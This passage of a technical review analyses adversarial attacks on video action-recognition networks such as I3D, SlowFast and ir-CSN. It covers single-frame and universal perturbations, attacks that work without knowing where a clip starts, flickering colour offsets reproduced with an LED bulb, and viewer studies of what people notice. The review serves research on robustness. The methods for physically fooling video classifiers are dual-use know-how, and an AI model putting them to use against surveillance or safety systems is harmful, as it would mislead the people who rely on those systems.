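The period of 4 could also come from the side connections from the fast pathway to the slow one. These also have a temporal stride, which OpenMMLab's code sets to the ratio of the two frame rates, here 4. Their filters have length 5 and a padding of 2 by default, so their windows lie in the same places as the eight windows of I3D. If these filters favoured the fifth position as strongly as I3D's first layer does, some of the vulnerability should have appeared at frames 3, 7, 11 and so on, but Hwang and colleagues report no such peaks. Filters that favour the middle position would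 add to the vulnerability of frames 1, 5, 9 and so on, which the slow pathway already receives.

### Why ir-CSN has no weak positions

ir-CSN was vulnerable nearly everywhere. At a limit of 16 grey levels, even its least vulnerable frame gave a fooling rate of 75.4%. Hwang and colleagues attribute the even pattern to the first convolutional layer and the first pooling layer, which both have a temporal stride of 1 and therefore treat all frames alike.

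The network does have temporal strides in later layers. In OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmaction.models.backbones.resnet3d_csn*, the four groups of layers after the first pooling have temporal strides of 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the implementation in the PyTorchVideo library has the same values. The 32 time steps thus shrink to 16, then 8, then 4. I3D also ends with 4 steps, because a later pooling layer in MMAction2's code combines its 8 steps in pairs. Both networks shorten the time axis by a factor of 8, but I3D does most of this before its layers have mixed the frames much.

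In ir-CSN, information from each frame spreads to neighbouring time steps before the first temporal stride discards any. The first layer and the three blocks after it each have filters that cover 3 time steps, so together they cover 1 + 4 · 2 = 9 frames. A frame in the middle of the clip can therefore influence 9 time steps at that depth, and discarding every second step still leaves 4 or 5 of them. This suggests that a stride makes a network use frames unevenly mainly when it comes early in the network, although Hwang and colleagues did not test the position of the strides separately.

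Fooling rates on ir-CSN rose near both ends of the clip, and frame 1 was the most vulnerable. Hwang and colleagues suggest zero padding as a likely reason, because it makes a perturbation at the edge stand out. Based on window counts alone, frame 1 should be less vulnerable than a middle frame, since the first layer uses it in two windows instead of three. Their suggestion could still be right, because a window partly filled with zeros contains less clean video to offset the altered frame.

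### Moving a perturbation to another frame

Hwang and colleagues also computed a perturbation for one frame and added it unchanged to another frame of the same clip. On I3D and SlowFast, this worked best when both frames were vulnerable. A simple explanation is that a 3D convolution applies the same filters at every time step. In I3D, frames 7 and 11 both enter through the fifth position of the filter, so the same perturbation causes the same kind of change in the first layer, one retained time step later for frame 11.

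Perturbations also transferred fairly well between adjacent frames on I3D and ir-CSN. This is unsurprising for ir-CSN, because its first layers process all frames the same way. It is less obvious for I3D, where adjacent frames enter through different positions of the filter, but these positions began as copies of the same image filter and may still respond to similar patterns. Transfer between adjacent frames was poor on SlowFast, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to the slow pathway receiving only one frame in four.

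### One perturbation for many videos

If a perturbation can move between positions, one picture might also work for many videos. For such a universal perturbation, Hwang and colleagues use the gradient averaged over K videos:

G = (1/K) Σₖ Σᵢ ∂J/∂Xₖ(i)

Here Xₖ(i) is frame i of video k, and the second sum covers the frame positions used in the computation. They used either the network's most vulnerable position alone or all eight vulnerable positions of I3D and SlowFast. In both cases, they tested the perturbation on the most vulnerable frame of 1,000 other videos.

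| Positions used to compute it | Videos used | Limit in grey levels | Networks | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most vulnerable | 1,500 | 32 | all three | over 80% |
| All eight vulnerable | 200 | 48 or 64 | I3D, SlowFast | over 90% |
| All eight vulnerable | 500 or 1,000 | 32, 48 or 64 | I3D, SlowFast | over 90% |

Using all eight positions gave better results and required fewer videos, possibly because each video then contributes eight gradients, taken at different moments. A sample of 200 videos can contain at most half of the 400 actions, so a perturbation computed from it that fools the network on over 90% of other videos must work well on actions missing from the sample.

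Hwang and colleagues chose the 1,000 test videos at random and do not say whether they removed those the network already misclassified. OpenMMLab's *Action Recognition Models* lists accuracies of about 73% for standard I3D networks on Kinetics-400. If they kept the misclassified videos and the network still got them wrong under attack, a rate of 80% would mean the attack fooled the network on about 73% of the videos it had classified correctly before the attack.

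### Attacking without knowing where the clip starts

A system classifying live video usually processes one clip after another, and an attacker may not know where each clip begins. A perturbation meant for frame 31 of a clip could therefore land on frame 30 or 32. Hwang and colleagues solved this by perturbing four frames in every 32, chosen so that their frame numbers leave different remainders when divided by 4. Because vulnerable positions recur every 4 frames, exactly one of the four perturbed frames falls on a vulnerable position wherever the clip starts.

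Their example uses frames 1, 10, 19 and 24 of the video, then frames 33, 42, 51 and 56, and so on. The table shows where these frames fall in a 32-frame clip:

| Clip starts at video frame | Perturbed positions in the clip | Vulnerable in I3D | Vulnerable in SlowFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 10, 19, 24 | 19 | 1 |
| 2 | 9, 18, 23, 32 | 23 | 9 |
| 3 | 8, 17, 22, 31 | 31 | 17 |
| 4 | 7, 16, 21, 30 | 7 | 21 |

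Starting one frame later lowers every frame's position by one. Any frame lost at the beginning is replaced by its repeat 32 frames later, whose position has the same remainder when divided by 4 because 32 is a multiple of 4. The simplest version perturbs the first four of every 32 frames.

With universal perturbations computed from 1,000 videos, this attack fooled I3D and SlowFast on more than 70% of clips at every limit tested. The rate was over 90% when the attacker could place the same kind of perturbation on the most vulnerable frame. Some drop is expected because, without synchronisation, the perturbation often falls on one of the seven other vulnerable positions. Hwang and colleagues point out that earlier attacks of this kind, including Pony and colleagues' flickering attack, had to account for every possible starting frame when computing the perturbation, whereas theirs does not.

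The attack perturbs four frames in every clip, or 12.5% of the total, so it is much less sparse than its name suggests. Its perturbations are also at least twice as strong as those Hwang and colleagues tested with viewers, which altered one frame per clip by up to 16 grey levels.

The example also assumes that the network uses consecutive video frames. The standard I3D networks in OpenMMLab's list are labelled "32x2x1", which according to OpenMMLab's *Tutorial 1* means one clip of 32 frames taken at an interval of 2. The period of 4 clip frames then spans 8 video frames, or about 0.27 seconds at 30 frames per second. An attacker would have to perturb eight frames in every 64, still 12.5% of the video, and choose them so that their frame numbers leave eight different remainders when divided by 8.

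### Does the stride cause the vulnerability?

Hwang and colleagues conclude that temporal strides and uneven use of frames cause the vulnerability. They have good evidence that these explain which frames are weak. The I3D calculation uses the network's strides, padding and weights, none of which come from the attack, and it correctly identifies the eight weak frames out of 32. The SlowFast explanation also gives the right eight. Neither match is likely to be a coincidence, although they worked out both explanations after seeing the patterns.

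The comparison between networks is weaker evidence because the three differ in much more than their strides. ir-CSN has 152 layers, while I3D and SlowFast have 50. In OpenMMLab, the standard I3D networks start from a network trained on images, whereas the ir-CSN network in the usage examples was first trained on a separate collection of videos. Any of these differences could affect how easily a network is fooled.

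A more direct test would be to train several copies of I3D that differ only in their temporal strides, and then attack each frame position as before. If the explanation is right, the vulnerable frames should move as follows:

| Stride of first layer | Stride of pooling | Position with the largest weight | Expected vulnerable frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | fifth | 3, 7, 11, …, 31 |
| 2 | 2 | third | 1, 5, 9, …, 29 |
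| 2 | 1 | fifth | 3, 5, 7, …, 31 |
| 1 | 1 | fifth | 3 to 32, about equally |

Each pair of strides would need several training runs, since the filter may come to favour different positions in different runs. If a network with both strides set to 1 still had a weak frame at every fourth position, the explanation would be wrong. Hwang and colleagues report no such experiment; all their results come from the three networks as downloaded.

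Retraining would also show whether removing the early strides makes a network safer. Hwang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to efforts to process time efficiently. Without the two early strides, the later layers would have to process 32 time steps instead of 8. But ir-CSN has no early strides, and changing any single frame still fooled it on at least three quarters of clips at the highest limit. The strides can explain which frames of I3D and SlowFast are weakest, but not why one frame is enough to fool ir-CSN. An I3D without early strides might become vulnerable at every frame.

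## How few frames suffice

Altering one frame can change a network's answer, but how often this works depends on the network, the dataset and the size of the change. The table combines results from four studies published between 2018 and 2022, all for untargeted white-box attacks on single clips.

| Study | Network | Dataset | Clip length | Frames changed | Size of change | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
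| Wei and colleagues | Recurrent | UCF101 | 40 | 40 | MAP 0.07 | 100% |
| | | | | 8 | MAP 0.61 | 100% |
| | | | | 4 | MAP 1.05 | 91.8% |
| | | | | 1 | MAP 1.93 | 59.7% |
| Hwang and colleagues | I3D | Kinetics-400 | 32 | 1 | At most 2, 4, 8, 16 grey levels | 83%, 95%, 99%, 100% |
| | SlowFast | Kinetics-400 | 32 | 1 | The same | 73%, 90%, 96%, 98% |
| | ir-CSN | Kinetics-400 | 32 | 1 | The same | 60%, 79%, 91%, 97% |
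| *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (DeepSAVA) | LSTM | UCF101, HMDB-51 | 40 | 1 | No fixed limit, up to 100 steps | 57.2%, 100% |
| | LSTM | UCF101 | 40 | 4 | The same | 93.5% |
| | I3D | UCF101, HMDB-51 | 40 | 1 | The same | 99.9%, 99.9% |
| | Inception-v3 | UCF101, HMDB-51 | 40 | 1 | The same | 70.4%, 74.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | C3D, LRCN | UCF101, HMDB-51 | 16 | About 3 | MAP 0.04 to 0.10, whole clip | 100% |

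The attackers also chose frames in different ways. Wei and colleagues changed the first frames of the clip, Hwang and colleagues changed the frame at the most vulnerable position, and Xu and colleagues changed the frames with the largest gradient weights. DeepSAVA searched for the best frames in each clip.

Two of the studies report similar results for recurrent networks. When Mu and colleagues ran Wei and colleagues' method on their own LSTM network, changing the first frame fooled it on 52.8% of UCF101 clips, and changing the first four fooled it on 91.3%. Wei and colleagues reported 59.7% and 91.8%. On HMDB-51, however, Mu and colleagues found a much higher rate for the same method, with one altered frame fooling their LSTM network on 95.2% of clips. They do not explain the difference.

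Wei and colleagues write that their attack needs at least 8 altered frames to reach a 100% fooling rate. However, they report the masked attack's fooling rates only for 1, 4, 8 and 40 frames, so 5, 6 or 7 might also have been enough.

### Fewer frames need stronger changes

An attacker who changes fewer frames has to change them more, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose k frames each have a gradient mass m, and the label changes once the loss has risen by R. To a first approximation, changing every colour value in these frames by ε raises the loss by ε·k·m, so ε has to be at least R/(k·m), which doubles when the number of frames is halved.

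In Wei and colleagues' results, MAP (which they call the perceptibility score) rises from 0.0698 to 1.9319 as the number of altered frames falls from 40 to 1. The average probably covers only the altered frames, since otherwise the change in the single frame would average about 77 grey levels, too much to be invisible as Wei and colleagues claim. The table shows both readings:

| Frames changed | Reported MAP | Average change in the altered frames, if MAP covers the whole clip | Average change over the whole clip, if MAP covers only the altered frames |
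|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.0698 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.6145 | 3.1 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.0504 | 10.5 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.9319 | 77 | 0.05 |

The fooling rate is a further reason to think that MAP covers only the altered frames. If MAP also covered the unaltered frames, a change of 77 grey levels would have fooled the recurrent network on only 59.7% of clips. That would make the network surprisingly robust, since Hwang and colleagues changed one frame by at most 16 levels and fooled each of their networks on at least 97% of clips, although the networks differ.

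On that reading, one altered frame with an average change of about 2 grey levels fooled the recurrent network on 60% of clips. This is close to the 60% to 83% that Hwang and colleagues found with a limit of 2 levels. The match is only approximate, because Wei and colleagues don't say how they combine a pixel's three colour changes into one number.

The rough calculation predicts that MAP in the altered frames will rise 40-fold when the number of altered frames falls from 40 to 1, but it rose only 28-fold. The attack also became less successful, so 1.93 is not the change needed to get the same result with one frame. Between 40 and 8 frames, where the fooling rate stayed at 100%, MAP rose 8.8-fold instead of the predicted 5-fold. One possible reason is that each further grey level raises the loss by less than the one before.

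The attack on all 40 frames may reach its 100% fooling rate only when the attacker can give the network unrounded numbers. If the average change is 0.07 grey levels, at most 14% of the colour values can have changed by half a level or more. Ordinary video files round colour values to whole levels, which would erase most of the changes.

The same trade-off appears in Hwang and colleagues' results, where the attack perturbs only one frame. On ir-CSN, the share of clips on which the attack failed fell from 40% to 21%, 9% and 3% as the perturbation limit rose from 2 grey levels to 4, 8 and 16. On I3D, it fell from 17% to 5%, 1% and about 0%.

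### One method, very different results

Hwang and colleagues also tried Wei and colleagues' method on their three convolutional networks. It fooled I3D on 81% of clips, SlowFast on 72% and ir-CSN on 68%. Hwang and colleagues attribute these rates to the method's design, which exploits how LSTM networks carry information forward in time.

Xu and colleagues' results appear to contradict this. They used the same kind of objective with fixed frames, and it fooled C3D on every clip they tried, although C3D has no recurrent memory. Mu and colleagues got a much lower rate on I3D than either of the other groups. The experiments differed in several ways:

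| Study | Network | Frames changed | Maximum steps | Limit on the change | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | C3D | 4 of 16 | 500 | None | 100% |
| Hwang and colleagues | I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 81%, 72%, 68% |
| Mu and colleagues | I3D | First of 40 | 100 | None | 10.1% |
| | I3D | First of 40 | 500 | ℓ2,1 norm of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 40.5%, 41.8%, 60% |
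| | I3D | First of 40 | 500 | SSIM of at least 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 | 8.1%, 10.1%, 12.9% |

Mu and colleagues report attack success rates from 8% to 60% for the same method, kind of network and frame. The rates therefore depend heavily on how long the attack may run and how the researchers limit the size of the change.

The number of steps probably explains part of the difference between Mu and colleagues' 10.1% and Xu and colleagues' 100%. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the attack with fixed frames needed an average of 144 steps on UCF101 and 177 on HMDB-51 to fool C3D. After 10 steps, it had not fooled the network on any HMDB-51 clip. With a maximum of 100 steps, many of these attacks would have counted as failures.

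The choice of limit can change which attack looks better. With an ℓ2,1 limit of 0.10, Wei and colleagues' method fooled I3D on 60% of clips, and DeepSAVA without its frame search fooled it on 58.2%. With an SSIM limit of 0.94, the rates were 12.9% for Wei and colleagues' method and 66.2% for DeepSAVA. DeepSAVA moves pixels as well as adding noise, and SSIM penalises small movements less than the ℓ2,1 norm does.

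Xu and colleagues also ignored the penalty on size until the label was wrong. Their fixed-frame baseline probably did the same, since they describe it as a different way of choosing frames. Wei and colleagues kept the weight λ constant, and too large a value makes the attack fail. Hwang and colleagues do not report their λ, so their lower rates could come from a poor choice of λ.

The explanation in terms of LSTM memory is therefore unproven. The objective doesn't require a recurrent network, since the attacker can compute gradients through a convolutional one just as well. Memory matters mainly for the choice of frames. The first frames are a good choice on a network that carries their effect forward, but I3D's filter has small weights at the position where the first frame enters. An attacker can correct this by changing only the mask.

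The reported gap also depends on the limit set for Hwang and colleagues' attack, and is large only at the higher limits. At the lowest limit, Wei and colleagues' method was 2 points behind that attack on I3D, at 81%, and ahead of it on ir-CSN (68% against 60%). Hwang and colleagues do not report how large the other method's perturbations were.

Xu and colleagues attacked C3D, which is older than the networks that Hwang and colleagues attacked. They changed a quarter of each clip and used only 101 videos from UCF101 and 51 from HMDB-51. Their result therefore does not prove that the method would reach 100% on the newer networks. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to run the method on recurrent and convolutional networks with the same dataset, number of frames, steps and limit, and tune λ and the choice of frames for each network.

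### Sparse perturbations and transfer

Sparsity seems to make perturbations transfer less well between networks. *Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition* (2022) describes an attack that uses a network trained on UCF101 to fool one trained on Kinetics-400. The attacker may submit up to 100 altered versions of each video, with changes of at most 4 grey levels. In one experiment, the attack also includes a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation:

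| Weight of the sparsity penalty | Deception rate | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 4.2 |
| 0.0001 | 27% | 3.9 |
| 0.001 | 25% | 3.4 |

The deception rate is the drop in the target network's accuracy divided by its accuracy on clean videos. It fell by about 22% between the first and last rows, while the ℓ1 norm fell by 19%. The perturbation became weaker overall, so the loss of transfer might be unrelated to how the changes are distributed.

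The ordinary attack takes a single step, but adding the penalty requires several. The 32% in the first row equals the paper's result for the single-step attack, so this row may not include the extra steps. Attacks with several steps transferred less well between datasets in the paper, with a deception rate of 10.5% for I-FGSM compared with 15.7% for plain FGSM. The extra steps may therefore also explain some of the fall from 32% to 27%. The fall from 27% to 25% is better evidence about the penalty, but it is small.

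This experiment also provides little evidence about changing fewer frames. The ℓ1 penalty applies to individual colour values and does not favour leaving whole frames unchanged. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes almost every value by the same magnitude.

The closest evidence on whether perturbing fewer frames reduces transfer between networks comes from comparing two studies. Wei and colleagues computed perturbations on the first 20 of 40 frames, and these transferred between LSTM and GRU networks on 97.1% of clips in one direction and 92.4% in the other. When Mu and colleagues used the same method on 7 of 40 frames, the rates were 79.3% and 64.4%. These lower rates are consistent with fewer frames reducing transfer, but in Mu and colleagues' test, perturbations from both networks also fooled a plain recurrent network on every clip, compared with 84.1% and 81.8%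 in Wei and colleagues' test. The two groups trained different networks, and neither varied the number of frames alone.

### Why there is no single minimum

The number of frames an attacker must alter differs from clip to clip. An attacker allowed to change four frames can change fewer, so with an ideal attack, the fooling rate at four frames includes every clip that needs four or fewer. On this reading, Wei and colleagues' results suggest that about 60% of clips needed one altered frame, another 32% needed two to four, and the remaining 8% needed five to eight.

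These numbers describe what one attack achieved, and a better attack may need fewer frames. Mu and colleagues tried several attacks on a single frame of each UCF101 clip, all with I3D and at most 100 steps:

| Attack on one frame | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Noise in the first frame | 10.1% |
| Moved pixels in the first frame | 30.0% |
| Both, in the first frame | 47.6% |
| Both, in a frame chosen by search | 99.9% |

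A researcher who had added noise only to the first frame might have concluded that nine in ten clips need more than one altered frame to be misclassified.

The number of frames needed also depends on the attacker's goal. When Xu and colleagues required a particular wrong label, their attack still succeeded on every clip, but it changed four or five of the 16 frames instead of about three, and MAP was 2.3 to 2.4 times as large. Frame counts are also hard to compare across clips of different lengths, since four frames are a quarter of a 16-frame clip but a tenth of a 40-frame clip.

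Establishing a true minimum requires proving that no perturbation of fewer frames can change the prediction, which is easy only for simple networks. Suppose a network classifies 40 frames separately and averages the probabilities, and in every frame it gives the correct label 0.90 and the closest rival 0.05. Even if the attacker can change these probabilities to 0 for the correct label and 1 for the rival in each altered frame, the correct label stays ahead after 18 frames are altered, so the attack needs at least 19. If the original probabilities were 0.50 and 0.45, two frames could be enough.

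## Flickering perturbations, and what viewers notice

An attack on a few frames leaves most of the clip clean but may change every pixel in the frames it alters. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (released in 2020, presented at CVPR 2021) instead changed every frame, adding the same colour to all the pixels of a frame. The colour differs from one frame to the next, so the video flickers. They write that viewers may not notice the flicker in some cases, and they also produced it in a real room with a light bulb. Hwang and colleagues later showed such flicker to viewers, who noticed it easily.

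### Three numbers per frame

The perturbation adds one offset for red, one for green and one for blue to each whole frame, so a clip of T frames needs 3T numbers. For the 90-frame clips that Pony and colleagues used with I3D, that is 270 numbers, compared with about 13.5 million if each pixel had its own offsets. The attack has a sparsity of 0% by Wei and colleagues' measure, but its pattern is simple enough for a lamp to reproduce roughly.

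Requiring every pixel in a frame to shift by the same amount makes each change less effective. The gradient for a frame's red offset is the sum of the red gradients at all 50,176 pixels, so positive and negative gradients cancel. Suppose 30,000 pixels have a gradient of +0.00001 and the other 20,176 have −0.00001. Raising red by one grey level everywhere raises the loss by about 0.10. If each pixel could move one level in its own best direction, the loss would rise by 0.50. This may be why the flicker that Pony and colleagues computed for single clips averages about 2.6 grey levels, while Wei and colleagues' attack on all 40 frames averaged about 0.07, though the networks and datasets also differed.

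The first layer of a network responds to a uniform offset only through the sum of a filter's weights in each frame. If wₖ is that sum at the filter's time position k, for one colour, an offset δ changes the filter's output at time t by:

Σₖ wₖ · δₜ₊ₖ

This holds away from the borders of the picture. A filter whose weights sum to zero within each frame, such as one that detects edges in a still image, does not respond to the offset. A filter whose weights sum to −1 in one frame and +1 in the next measures how much the picture brightens between them. It responds to flicker but not to a constant offset, and its response depends on the order of the offsets.

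### The margin loss

Let p be the probability of the correct label and q the highest probability of any other label. Pony and colleagues define the loss in two steps, with a margin m of 0.05:

ℓₘ = p − q + m

ℓ = max(0, min(ℓₘ²/m, ℓₘ))

| p | q | ℓₘ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| 0.41 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |

The loss reaches zero when the wrong label leads by 5 percentage points, and from then on the optimisation only makes the flicker weaker and smoother. The squared part makes the loss shrink gradually near that point, because a loss that switched on and off abruptly had caused convergence problems. For a targeted attack, p and q swap roles, and the loss reaches zero when the chosen label leads every other label by the margin.

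In the example that Pony and colleagues plot, the label changed at step 40 of the optimisation. The flicker then weakened, and by step 600 the wrong label's lead had settled at the margin of 0.05.

### Thickness and roughness

The attacker minimises the loss plus two penalties:

λ(β₁D₁ + β₂D₂) + ℓ

D₁, the thickness penalty, is the average squared offset over all frames and colours. D₂, the roughness penalty, has two parts. One is the average squared difference between successive offsets, δₜ − δₜ₋₁. The other is the average squared second difference, δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁, which is large when the offset reverses direction suddenly. The weights β₁ and β₂ are both 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

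Pony and colleagues report results with two simpler measures that use absolute values instead of squares, both given as percentages of the full range. Thickness is the average size of the offset, which is the same as MAP over the whole clip. Roughness is the average size of the change from one frame to the next.

Take a five-frame clip in which red, green and blue all shift by 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1 grey levels. The offsets add up to 10, so the thickness is 2 grey levels, or 0.8% of the range. The differences between successive frames are 1, 2, −2 and −1, which gives a roughness of 6/4 = 1.5 levels, or 0.6%. The second differences are 1, −4 and 1. D₁ is therefore 26/5 = 5.2, and D₂ is 10/4 + 18/3 = 8.5. The table compares this pattern with three others of the same thickness:

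| Offsets | Thickness | Roughness | D₁ | D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 5.2 | 27.7 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 250 |

The middle two patterns contain the same offsets in a different order, so only the roughness measures differ between them. Both penalties are highest for the last pattern, a flash in a single frame, but the ℓ2,1 norm is the same for all four. Pony and colleagues' penalties therefore discourage temporal sparsity. The researchers write that their aim was to keep people from noticing the change, not to change few frames.

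The two penalties trade off against each other. When Pony and colleagues attacked one clip and penalised only thickness, the perturbation had a thickness of 0.87% and a roughness of 1.24%. Penalising only roughness made it nearly twice as strong, with a thickness of 1.66%, but it changed about half as fast, with a roughness of 0.60%.

### From one clip to every clip

These are the results in the 2020 version of the paper, all for I3D and Kinetics-400:

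| Attack | Fooling rate | Thickness | Thickness in grey levels | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single clip | 100% | 1.0% | 2.6 | 0.83% |
| Single clip, any time shift | 100% | 3.3% | 8.4 | 3.3% |
| All clips of one action (triple jump) | 85.1% | 9.6% | 24 | 5.5% |
| Universal, untargeted | 92.1% | 15.5% | 40 | 15.7% |
| Universal, targeted | 84.1% | 11.6% | 30 | 11.6% |
| Universal, any time shift | 83.0% | 12.9% | 33 | 12.0% |

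A universal flicker is about 12 to 16 times as thick as one computed for a single clip. In the untargeted version, the colour also jumps by an average of 40 grey levels from one frame to the next. The flicker for the triple jump had a lower fooling rate, but it was also much weaker, so the lower rate does not mean that a single action is harder to attack than all of them together.

To make attacks that work with any time shift, Pony and colleagues shifted the pattern by a random number of frames at each step of the optimisation. One resulting pattern repeated every 8 frames, although the method did not require it. This may be because I3D's strides shorten the time axis by a factor of 8. A pattern with this period can align with the network in only 8 ways, however long the clip is.

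*NetFlick* (Chang, Sheybani and colleagues, 2023) used the same two penalties on other networks. Its main target was a neural network that compresses video, and an action recognition model then classified the decompressed result. It tested the attack on Jester, a collection of hand gestures, and limited each offset to 0.2, which would be 51 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. TPN in the table is a network that combines features at several speeds.

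| Network | Single clip, untargeted | Single clip, targeted | Universal, computed on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 96.3% | 92.6% | 83.3% |
| TPN | 97.2% | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| I3D | 98.1% | 95.3% | 85.1% |

The networks misclassified about a tenth of the clean videos, and Chang and colleagues count every misclassified video as a success. Removing these initial errors would lower the 83.3% success rate to no lower than about 81%. A bigger problem is that they compared their flicker with random flicker for its effect on compression but not on classification. A gesture classifier might fail often under any flicker of that strength.

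### Does the order of the colours matter?

Pony and colleagues did include such controls for their own attack. They attacked I3D and three networks from Tran and colleagues' 2017 study: R(2+1)D, R3D and MC3. R3D uses ordinary 3D convolutions, and MC3 uses them only in its early layers. They compared the computed universal flicker with three kinds of random flicker. The first had offsets drawn uniformly from the permitted range, the second jumped between the two ends of that range, and the third used the computed offsets shuffled in time.

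At a limit of 20% on I3D, the computed flicker fooled the network on 93% of clips, and the same flicker with its offsets shuffled fooled it on 42%. Shuffling leaves the thickness unchanged, so the 51-point difference depends on the order of the offsets. The shuffled version's 42% shows that strong flicker in general causes much of the damage.

However, shuffling the pattern also changes its roughness and how the flicker is divided between slow and fast changes. Playing the computed pattern backwards would be a stricter control, since it preserves thickness, roughness and the strength of every frequency. If the reversed pattern fooled I3D much less often, that would mean the network is sensitive to the flicker's direction in time.

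Flicker computed on the attacked network worked better than random flicker on all four networks and at every limit. On the three networks from Tran and colleagues, flicker computed on one of the others worked better than random flicker but less well than flicker computed on the attacked network. This shows that the perturbation transfers, although the three networks are closely related. Chang and colleagues' universal results are better evidence of transfer because their networks have less in common, but those results lack a control.

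### The light bulb

A uniform colour offset resembles a change in the lighting, so Pony and colleagues tried to produce it with a colour LED bulb. A camera filmed a person in a room at 25 frames per second, and a computer ran I3D on the most recent 90 frames (3.6 seconds) about twice a second. Each window started 12 or 13 frames after the previous one, so the flicker pattern had to work with any time shift. In one demonstration, the network labelled a person "juggling balls" under normal light and "skydiving" when the bulb flickered.

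Pony and colleagues also tried a version that needs a weaker flicker but more knowledge of the scene. They recorded the scene beforehand without flicker, computed a pattern for that recording, and then played the pattern through the bulb in a similar scene. In the ironing example, the person stood in a different position and wore different clothes than in the recording. They report that the attack remained very effective.

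The bulb only approximates the computed perturbation. The digital attack adds the same offset to every pixel, whereas light from a bulb changes a white shirt much more than a dark sofa. The camera may also adjust its exposure and colour balance, which would cancel part of the change. A bulb cannot subtract light, so a negative offset requires dimming it below its average level. An attacker would therefore have to calibrate the bulb to the room and the camera.

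The evidence for the bulb attack is videos of a few scenes, which show that it can work in a room but not how often. A caption in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) gives the bulb a 93% fooling rate across several networks, but that number comes from the digital attack on I3D. The survey also calls the offset practically unnoticed by people and describes the bulb test as the only physical attack on action recognition in the recent literature.

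Chang and colleagues repeated the bulb test, this time to measure the flicker's effect on the neural compressor. They switched on the flicker at frame 75 of a continuous video. The quality of the decompressed video fell by up to 6.5 decibels, and the compressed video needed up to 1.6 times as much data. They did not report how the action recognition models performed under the bulb. They call the light imperceptible but did not test this on viewers.

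*Across Viewpoints and Time* (October 2026) tests a physical attack that uses printed textures instead of light. It reports a 28.2% success rate for the printed and filmed textures against action recognition on V-JEPA2-L, a recent video model, which was 5.1 points higher than an earlier method. Strong blur weakened the attack. The result does not directly measure flicker, but the rate is far below the 90% or more that is common in digital attacks.

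At 25 frames per second, a bulb that changes once per frame can flicker at 12.5 cycles per second (Hz) at most, which is well within the visible range. *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz* confirms that people stop seeing the flicker of a uniform light at about 65 Hz. An attack on face recognition, described in *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (2023), uses an LED that switches too fast for the eye. Many cameras record a picture row by row, so the fast switching leaves dark bands across each frame. The perturbation is then no longer a uniform offset, and it depends on how the camera records the picture.

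### What fifteen viewers noticed

Hwang and colleagues had criticised flickering attacks because people notice artefacts that change over time more easily than artefacts within a picture. In their own attack, the altered frame appears for only 33 or 40 milliseconds. They compared the two attacks in a study with 15 viewers. They made 48 altered clips from 4 source videos, using the three networks and four limits from their main experiments.

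The participants watched the original and the altered clip in random order, for three seconds each, with a grey picture in between. They then said whether they had noticed a difference. Some pairs were the same original video shown twice, which showed how often people reported a difference that did not exist. The participants also compared the altered frames with the originals as still images, for two seconds each.

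Viewers reported a difference less often for clips with one altered frame than for identical pairs. They noticed the flickering attack easily. The altered frames were also easy to notice as still images when the change was large. Two clips attacked on I3D show the contrast:

| Limit in grey levels | Clip 1, still image | Clip 1, video | Clip 2, still image | Clip 2, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 7% |
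| 4 | 40% | 7% | 53% | 0% |
| 8 | 87% | 7% | 87% | 13% |
| 16 | 87% | 0% | 93% | 7% |

At the highest limit, 13 or 14 of the 15 participants saw the change in the still image, but only one or none saw it in the video. Printed frames are therefore a poor guide to what viewers notice. A single noisy frame seems more visible in print than it is in motion. A frame from a flickering video may look normal in print, because the viewer cannot see that its colour differs from the next frame's.

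The difference probably arises because the one-frame attack raises some pixels and lowers others, so the average brightness of the picture hardly changes. The flickering attack shifts the whole picture at once, throughout the clip.

The study is small. If 18% of viewers could notice a change, a group of 15 would still miss it about one time in twenty. The 48 clips also came from only four videos, and a change may be easier to see against a clear sky than in a crowd. The result for one-frame attacks is still fairly strong, because the conditions favoured detection. Participants knew that there might be a difference, and they saw the original seconds before or after the altered clip.

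The same conditions make the result for flicker harder to interpret. Someone who watches only the altered video has nothing to compare it with, and may take a slight flicker for a fault in the lighting. Pony and colleagues similarly argue that people may notice their stronger patterns without suspecting an attack. In their account of the study, Hwang and colleagues also don't report the flicker's thickness or roughness, although both vary widely between clips. They were comparing their own method with a competing one, and neither group had an outside party run the test.

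Pony and colleagues' claim is also narrower than some summaries suggest. They write that the flicker may be unnoticeable in some cases and concede that universal patterns can become strong enough for people to see. The study contradicts the general claim that flicker is invisible, but not the claim that viewers might miss a weak flicker in some clips. To test the narrower claim, researchers would have to show viewers single-clip patterns of different strengths, both with and without the original clip for comparison.

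### What the usual measures miss

MAP alone is useless for this question because it ignores frame order. All four patterns in the five-frame example have a MAP of 2, including the constant offset, which does not flicker.

Structural similarity (SSIM), which Mu and colleagues used to limit their attack, has the same weakness when it is an average over frames. It is also lenient toward uniform offsets, which leave the contrast and structure of a picture unchanged and affect only the brightness part of the formula:

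(2ab + C) / (a² + b² + C)

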